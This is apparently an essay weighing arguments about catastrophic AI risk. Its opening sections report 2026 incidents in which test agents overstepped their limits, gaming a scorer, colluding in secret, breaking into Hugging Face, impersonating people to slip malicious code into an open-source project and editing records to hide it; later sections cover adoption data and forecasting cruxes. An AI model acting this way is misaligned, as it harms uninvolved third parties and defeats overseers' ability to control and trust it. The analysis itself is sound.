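OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate on its premises for six days. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent has to use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some tasks were impossible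 because the flaw couldn't be used to reach the flag.

The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but around 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they concluded from a paper about the test that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. So they began a joint effort to deceive the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part.

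The belief was wrong. OpenAI wasn't using any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The investigators used AI to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
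| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100 agents, the main reason was to understand the scorer. These figures are approximate because the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

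Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that its task was impossible, its peers were taking part, and it should continue. Another agent refused to take part, and one talked a colleague out of emailing a real researcher under false pretences. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, and saw none that tried.

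This bears directly on Brooks's objection that a program couldn't be clever enough to cause serious trouble in pursuit of its goals without understanding that trouble. The agents often did understand it, at least in the sense that they described it in writing, but most carried on.

The evidence on self-preservation is less favourable to the pessimists. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Several had already rated their chances of a good score as low, so the sacrifice was small, but their behaviour still looks more like teamwork than like each agent protecting its own goal. Such teamwork could also be a problem, because many safety plans depend on one AI system reporting another.

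The incident also complicates the finding that long tasks make AI incoherent. The agents divided up their work, kept at it for days and invented a way to sign messages so that others couldn't impersonate them. But they were pursuing something they didn't need, because they were mistaken about the scorer, and they sometimes wrecked their own runs or got in one another's way.

Greenblatt notes in his own summary (2026) that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They mostly aimed their deceptions at the automated scorer. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had used internally and called "highly persistent", while GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5%.

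Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Some of them wrote that their access had stopped working and that they would wait for it to return, which is less resistance than one would expect from a superintelligence.

The investigators could not choose which dates they examined. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorized message boards during training from May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, though the investigators say no redaction affected their conclusions except where they note it.

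### The British tests

Two weeks after the break-in, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had been testing seven models on simulated computer networks, with open internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of the 122 test runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

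Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or about 3%. These percentages are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and the runs weren't independent because agents in later runs found and used accounts it had left behind.

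In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

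AISI concluded that the agent did this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe the task couldn't be solved within the rules. This mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents sometimes overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI isn't certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

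Other cases became public in the same months. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

### Rebellion or carelessness?

The more alarming reading of these incidents is that AI systems took serious, large-scale unauthorized action against people who had nothing to do with the tests. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, gave her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". AISI said it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

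A calmer reading, which LeCun applies to the Hugging Face attack, is that the agents did what people had set them to do in badly built tests. Developers had told them to break into things, sometimes gave them impossible tasks, and left them a way out. Scientific American points out that AISI's agents didn't have to escape, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. This reading is an example of what Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty, that the danger from AI comes from human mistakes and that reducing those mistakes is enough.

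Their answer to that argument applies here. If every preventable harm counts as a human mistake, then avoiding mistakes would trivially keep us safe, but that doesn't tell anyone which mistakes to look for. Open internet access had been common practice in tests like these, and staff at AISI, a specialist safety body, had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. They didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

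The two readings agree about motive more than they seem to. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the agents' conduct "genie behavior". A genie has no grudge against the person making the wish, but grants it in a way that person would never have agreed to. So LeCun and Pinker appear to have been right that these systems had no urge to dominate, and Russell was right that they could do harm without one.

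The incidents don't show that a system could overcome human efforts to stop it. The agents got deep into one company's network, but the company was able to revoke their access. A single volunteer foiled the most determined deception AISI had seen by reading a proposed change carefully.

The main disagreement is about whether better containment will keep working. AISI is now restricting internet access in these tests and adding monitoring that can block an agent as it acts. These are sensible fixes, and LeCun can fairly say they were always available. But they are easier to make in a laboratory than elsewhere, because customers want agents that can use the internet, send emails and change code. An agent with those abilities can also use them against other people.

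## The rebuttal that AI is an ordinary technology and the alarm a distraction

How quickly people give AI such abilities is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it is an ordinary technology. They set out this view in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI methods, the products that use them and the adoption of those products advance at different speeds.
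2. AI affects society mainly through adoption, which is slow, so its largest effects will take decades.
3. A system's power depends on its surroundings as well as on its capability.
4. People can therefore keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.
5. Governments should make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so calling AI normal doesn't mean its effects will be small. They describe a future in which AI is far more advanced and people spend a growing share of their work controlling it. They expect AI to cause the same kinds of harm as earlier technologies, such as inequality. They call this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A median is the middle of a range, so someone could accept their forecast and still give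 extinction a 5% chance.

The word *normal* may also be misleading. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan seems to allow for gradual progress over the next few decades to something very much like AGI. If so, the author thinks "normal" is the wrong name for it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

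### Why adoption takes so long

In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan uses programming to illustrate the stages. Language models came first, followed by code editors that use them. People then began using those editors to make simple apps for themselves.

Faster research might do little to shorten the time before new methods are widely used. If researchers took two years to find a method, companies took three more to turn it into products, and most organizations took another 15 to adopt them, the whole process would take 20 years. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the total would fall only to 18.2 years.

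Safety is one reason for the delay. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor on a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as who will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to test for every situation that might arise. For example, the medical-records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

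The AI Futures Project, which published the fast-moving *AI 2027* scenario, replies that the boldest adopters will set the pace and that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that many people who use AI use it little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

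### What the adoption figures show

More recent figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, six percentage points a year, half of all firms will be using AI in a little under five years. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would have roughly quadrupled over a similar period.

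Larger companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%, which suggests that using more agents hasn't yet affected earnings at many more companies. The figure doesn't measure the size of the effects, so earnings could still be growing at the companies that already benefit.

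Even in software, which should be the easiest case for AI, the gains shrink before they reach customers. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan reported their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

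A bottleneck could explain the gap. If writing code is 36% of the work of releasing software, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, releases rise by about 30%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only 56% unless testing, reviewing and deciding what to build also got faster. The 36% is the share that fits the two results, and the true share may differ.

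All this is what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But a much more disruptive technology might look the same in its early years, because adoption often starts slowly and then speeds up. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson says the economy so far looks as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But he is much more worried than they are about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

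### Harm before anyone adopts the product

Thompson's position is consistent, because slow adoption doesn't prevent misuse. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. They explained that their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. The Census and McKinsey figures therefore support their argument about jobs but provide almost no evidence about safety.

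The AI Futures Project argues that the adopters who matter most are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory knows how to use its newest model and faces few regulations on doing so. In the invented timetable, it could put a new system to work after 0.2 years, when most organizations would still be 18 years from adopting it. If that system helped to design a better one, the laboratory could go through many generations before the rest of the economy had adopted the first.

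Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their original essay that their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". The attack on Hugging Face is a clear counterexample, because it came mainly from a model that only OpenAI's own staff could use, as the company confirmed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

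In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, they acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity. The concession is substantial because, if dangerous behaviour can begin inside a laboratory, slow adoption elsewhere provides much less protection.

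Those who see AI as an ordinary technology think their prediction of continuity has held up. The public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and it reacted fiercely. On this view, society gets small warnings before large disasters and has time to respond. The incidents show that warnings can come early. But people learn only about the agents they catch, so the known cases would look clumsy even if other agents had hidden their tracks well.

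Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will suddenly begin to improve itself. They expect companies to keep automating AI research gradually, as they have for years. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump but says the growth could still be extremely steep, like the face of Mount Everest. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, *At a glance*, includes one from August 2026 titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Even if that is true, agents can speed up research that people direct, as METR thinks they have at Anthropic.

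### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply to the AI Futures Project that a very capable system isn't necessarily a powerful one, where power means the ability to change one's surroundings. In an interview quoted in *AI Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan says power depends on both the AI system and the environment where people deploy it, "and that environment is something that we control". For example, a model without internet access might write a perfect fraudulent email but couldn't send it.

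The AI Futures Project responds mainly to a different claim in the same passage of their essay, Kelly's objection that intelligence has no single scale. It cites a parody that uses this reasoning to prove that no machine could be larger than a person. The parody answers the point about measurement well but doesn't address power. A mediocre system that runs an electricity grid could do more damage than a brilliant one that can only print text on a screen.

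The weakness in Narayanan's argument is its reliance on "control". OpenAI controlled the environment of its tests and still left its agents a way out. Control becomes harder when agents run on other people's computers, as Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, explains in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*. To shut down a rogue agent, someone would have to trace the harm to it, find the person responsible and the hardware it was running on, and have a way to force that hardware off, which could be in another country. Joseph finds it helpful to think of self-governing agents as something like a new species, a view that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay to oppose.

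They now qualify their claim about control. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that securing AI agents takes more than 30-year-old security techniques. People will keep control of more capable agents, they argue, only if they invest enough in it. They want research on better controls, tools that make existing techniques easy to use, and changes within companies so that staff use them. They also want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. They still think extra money would achieve more in this work than in alignment, which tries to change how the AI itself behaves.

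Cars show that familiar safety methods can succeed, though many people may die first. Narayanan notes that for the first several decades of motoring, people held drivers, not manufacturers, responsible for safety. The United States didn't pass a national vehicle safety law until 1966, when about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. Safety then improved greatly, partly because investigators could study each crash and engineers could change the next model. That approach works for any AI accident that leaves people able to learn from it, but it wouldn't work for the one Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Swoboda and colleagues make the same point when they say humanity would probably get only one chance.

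### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan base their policy advice on doubts that governments can keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it. They see no physical bottleneck to building AI comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and the techniques are well known. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. To enforce a ban on spreading dangerous capabilities, governments would have to license models, restrict research, and tighten these rules as AI improved.

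They prefer defences that work wherever an attack comes from. When the internet let malicious programs spread by themselves, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and fixed it faster, all without a government ban on computers. Tools that find security flaws far faster than any unaided person have been free to download for years, and defenders have generally gained more from them than attackers because defenders have better access to their own systems. Against biological weapons, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not AI was involved in the attack.

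Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition to the internet was painful, and that for a while a teenager could take down major websites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, which the American government does badly. A critic could add that if attackers can get today's most dangerous capabilities within a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, hospitals have very little time to prepare.

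Resilience measures such as better-defended hospitals would help against criminals and clumsy agents, but much less against a superintelligence that could find flaws faster than people could fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't plan for a superintelligence because they think the usual idea of one is incoherent, so their policy is sufficient only if they are right about that.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

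Other critics argue that the attention given to extinction leads people to neglect the harm that AI is doing now, such as spreading misinformation, invading privacy and treating some groups unfairly. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles and interviews, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions and their companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

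Swoboda's team finds little evidence for any of these links. In 2024 the governor of California vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several about deepfakes. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. The team also cites a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while concern about extinction was rising. But the team accepts that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased text from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

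Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasized its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks.

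Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe overall. The headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. It is weaker evidence about governments and newspapers, because a parliament has limited time and a front page has limited space. A few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

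Even if the alarm does distract people from other problems, that is little evidence about whether the danger is real. A hospital that spends too much time on fire drills may neglect hand-washing, but it could still catch fire, and how it should divide its effort depends partly on how likely a fire is. Someone who says extinction deserves no attention because bias is already hurting people has assumed that the chance of extinction is very small, which needs its own argument. The same applies to the writer Cal Newport, who suggests in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that the main AI story of summer 2026 should have been the laboratories' uncertain finances, since laboratories close to bankruptcy could still be careless with dangerous systems.

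Narayanan and Kapoor's position doesn't require ignoring present harms. A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that they oppose aggressive laws aimed at superintelligence, but that their argument doesn't extend to laws about deepfakes or lost jobs.

### Is the real danger human?

LeCun's reading of the Hugging Face attack was an example of the argument from human frailty, which blames the danger on human failings such as carelessness, misuse and too much trust. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument this way: people have good reasons to reduce those failings anyway, so they don't need to spend much on studying an AI takeover.

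People do trust AI too much. In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The AI Futures Project says that Grok's owners took it down briefly and restored it, and that millions of people went back to asking it factual questions. The project uses the episode to show how recklessly people adopt AI, but it is an equally good example of how fragile AI is.

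Misuse could also be catastrophic without any machine having bad goals. Swoboda's team cites researchers who used a drug-design AI to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, though sceptical of doom forecasts, agrees that software needn't be autonomous to do terrible damage. So saying that people are the real danger changes the explanation of a catastrophe but doesn't make it less likely. If a terrorist used AI to design a plague that killed everyone, it would still be an existential catastrophe.

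Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that fixing human failings would be enough. Separate groups of researchers could each act responsibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combined their results. People may also be unable to overcome their limitations in time. Hinton and LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one leading expert must be badly wrong, which is reason to doubt that people can spot their own mistakes. Learning which mistakes matter most also requires studying how a takeover might happen, though the argument was supposed to make that work unnecessary.

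The rebuttal's remaining point, about priorities, is sensible. Better security, training and regulation would reduce several risks at once, so they deserve funding even from people who doubt that AI will ever seek power.

### Is the alarm a sales pitch?

The AI Now Institute's complaint that warnings make AI look all-powerful came up again after the Hugging Face attack. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the institute, says in its *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI escape responsibility for poor engineering while presenting its models as extremely powerful. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* accuses the industry of cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are dangerous because they are so brilliant, and adds that the industry now seems to believe it.

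Companies do exaggerate. In May 2026 Google claimed its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied existing work. They still thought the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

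The claim that fear of extinction brings in money is harder to support. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda's team finds no evidence that warnings caused the growth. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and could have caused both the investment and the alarm. The claim also fits poorly with the history of tobacco and energy companies, which usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety, which would be hard to explain if it wanted such warnings to be publicized.

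People also have motives both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down. A company that sells AI may want it to seem powerful, but it may also want to avoid regulation. Nick Clegg called for attention to AI's current problems over speculation about its future while he was Meta's president of global affairs. Writers who warn of doom sell books, but Narayanan and Kapoor are also turning their essay into one. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of that essay, suggests that it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, "myself included". Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the danger, so a wish to promote his employer can't explain his warnings.

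A warning from a company that benefits from issuing it can still carry a little information. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. You think a company would issue a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 70% of the time if it weren't, because warnings are good for business. A warning should then raise your estimate only to about 11%. If you decide that the company was equally likely to issue the warning either way, your estimate should stay at 10%.

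## What observations would tell the two views apart

An observation can separate the two views only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable it is. If agents would break out of their tests in 60% of worlds where AI is dangerous and 20% of worlds where it isn't, a break-out has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of danger. Company warnings are weak evidence because they are about as probable under either view.

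To update a belief, turn it into odds, which are the chance that it's true divided by the chance that it's false, and multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't raises those odds to 2.5, a probability of about 71%. Someone who starts at 0.12% and accepts the same ratio ends up at about 1.2%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70. The second person would need a ratio of about 208 to reach the first person's starting point of 20%.

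Those starting points are the final medians of two groups that the Forecasting Research Institute paid to argue with each other for two months.

### Two months of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise, which ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, including safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarize the other's view and look for questions whose answers might change their minds.

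The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The team defined this narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population under a million, or yearly output under $1 trillion, for a million years. A future in which AI permanently ruled billions of people wouldn't count.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups persuaded each other even less than these small changes suggest. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

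Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same words the other used. The difficulty of killing the last few survivors doesn't explain it either, because the medians were still 32% and 1% when the team asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

### The questions that might have changed their minds

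A crux, in this study, was a question with an answer by 2030 that would change someone's estimate for 2100. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. They turned 33 into questions for quick forecasts of ten minutes or so, and four into questions that people worked on for about an hour. These are some of the median answers:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it: concerned | Chance of it: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
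|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| The computing power needed for a top score in a major field of AI falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.3% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system because it sought power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |
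| Two major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction by AI at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |

The sceptics would become about ten times as worried if evaluators found those abilities. A theoretical solution to alignment wouldn't affect their level of worry at all, but it would greatly reassure the concerned group. Each group would also learn a lot if people it already trusts changed their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the possibility of alignment researchers becoming less worried said it would make no difference to them.

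The evaluators' question did the most to reduce disagreement, but the effect was small. The middle pair of all 121 possible pairings was a sceptic whom the team calls Blake and a concerned participant called Yael. Blake began at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators find the abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, widening the gap. If 2030 arrives without such a finding, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. Both think a finding is less likely than not, so the second case gets more weight in the average, and they can expect the gap to shrink by about 5%, or roughly one point, mainly because Yael would probably become less worried.

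The sceptics' answers also imply likelihood ratios of about 10 for the rise from 0.1% to 1% and about 13 for the rise to 1.3% after two deadly events. If the events behind both rises happened and were independent evidence, someone at 0.12% would rise to about 14%, still below where the concerned group finished. But the evidence would overlap, since an AI that can kill large numbers of people twice can probably also avoid shutdown. The team didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once.

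The median person in each group would learn nothing about the risk from knowing whether American economic growth would average 4%, whether AI would write academic reviews and bestselling apps by itself, or whether the government would require testing. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 said it would raise the risk, often because it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight said it would lower the risk, since people would have to control AI well to get that much use out of it. The other four said it would do neither.

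These conditional forecasts are fragile. Concerned participants' median estimate of catastrophe rose to 37% when they spent ten minutes on the two deadly events, but fell to 17% when they spent about an hour, with individual answers then ranging from 6% to 90%. Some presumably thought that deaths on that scale would make governments act. Rosenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that people can forecast technology several decades ahead, and that with so few participants, the ranking of most cruxes could be due to chance.

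### Whether any crux has resolved

Nearly all the questions run until 2030, but the incidents of 2026 may already have settled one. That question is whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior". This includes hacking, taking over computing resources, and manipulating people, if the AI does so autonomously. OpenAI paused work on its latest models after its agents hacked Hugging Face.

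A strict judge could still answer no. OpenAI's pauses were temporary, so it's debatable whether OpenAI tried to disable anything, and the agents were taking a test in which people had told them to break into software. A lenient judge would say that nobody told them to break into Hugging Face. The sceptics gave this event a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%, so a yes would favour the concerned group's short-term forecasts. But it would barely narrow the main disagreement, because the median sceptic's estimate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

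The evaluators' question is further from resolving yes. It requires evaluators to conclude that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid deactivation. The agents at Hugging Face gained resources, but the company shut them out. The question's detailed criteria may also be uneven in difficulty. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement objected that a version of the replication test would take a team of human engineers to pass, because the most advanced models run on specialized hardware, while the other criteria were much easier.

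AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad five years earlier than specialists had expected and ten years earlier than superforecasters had. Yet a question about AI solving new mathematical problems hardly changed anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. So people who underestimated the speed of progress can keep their view of the danger without contradicting what they said in 2023.

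### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups came much closer when the team asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer time. The list included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median chance that AI would cause at least one of these in the next thousand years was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. They disagreed about when:

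| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. The agreement is also weaker than it looks, because the same total can include people worried about extinction and people worried about widespread misery. Still, people who expect a 30% chance of disaster are saying that the danger probably won't cause extinction this century, not that it is a phantom.

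These sceptics also think AGI is likely this century. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of tasks that still needed people. They also gave a 20% chance, against the concerned group's 4%, that people would develop such AI but not deploy it widely, perhaps because of its cost or because they decided not to.

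### Who has to prove what

Most of the remaining disagreement seems to come from different starting assumptions. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years will soon die out, while the concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans will continue to live safely alongside something more intelligent than they are, given that many large mammals died out when humans arrived.

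The risk estimate also depends on the starting point. Sceptics tended to say that many things must go wrong before everyone dies. If there are four such things, each with an even chance, the risk is about 6%. Concerned participants tended to say that many things must go right for people to survive, and if there are four of those, each with an even chance, the risk is about 94%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out this second argument when they listed the other side's best points, so they may not have fully understood the other side's case.

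Another reader there defended placing the burden of proof on the concerned side. No technology has ever driven humanity extinct, so anyone who predicts that one will has to explain why the future will be different. A third reader agreed and added that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He thought that if such an argument barely persuades people chosen for their good forecasting record, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. His point has some force, though these forecasters had also underestimated AI progress.

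People who update consistently can't expect their own opinion to move in a particular direction on average. So someone at 0.12% must think there is at most a 0.6% chance of ever reaching 20%, because a higher chance would already put their estimate above 0.12%. Someone at 20% can consistently think there is up to an 80% chance of ending up at 0.12%. A committed sceptic is therefore almost certain in advance that nothing will be persuasive, which Rosenberg and colleagues give as one reason why their cruxes had so little effect. The sceptics may be right to be that sure, but their failure to move during two months of discussion isn't additional evidence that the arguments were bad, since anyone would have predicted it from their starting point.

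A danger can also deserve attention without being proved to exist. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) answers critics who dismissed existential risk from AI, including an editorial in *Nature* that contrasted it with "actual risks" and a *Washington Post* article that called it "purely hypothetical". It argues that the larger the possible disaster, the less probable it has to be to merit concern. Several of the sceptics agreed. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% implies almost ten million expected deaths in a world population of eight billion. That justifies research and planning, though not necessarily a long delay with large drawbacks of its own.

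### Can anyone test a prediction of doom?

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares, who predict extinction, don't present "a testable theory that can be falsified with data". *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply that quotes this passage, says Yudkowsky's love of metaphor is an unfortunate quirk that makes his case sound weaker but doesn't make it irrelevant. It also suggests that AI systems may not try to take over until they know they can.

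That suggestion is plausible, but it shows what the critics are worried about. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, good behaviour before then is almost as likely from a dangerous AI as from a safe one, so it is barely evidence of safety. But someone who treats every instance of bad behaviour as evidence of danger has to treat good behaviour as at least weak evidence of safety, because otherwise their estimate of the risk can only rise.

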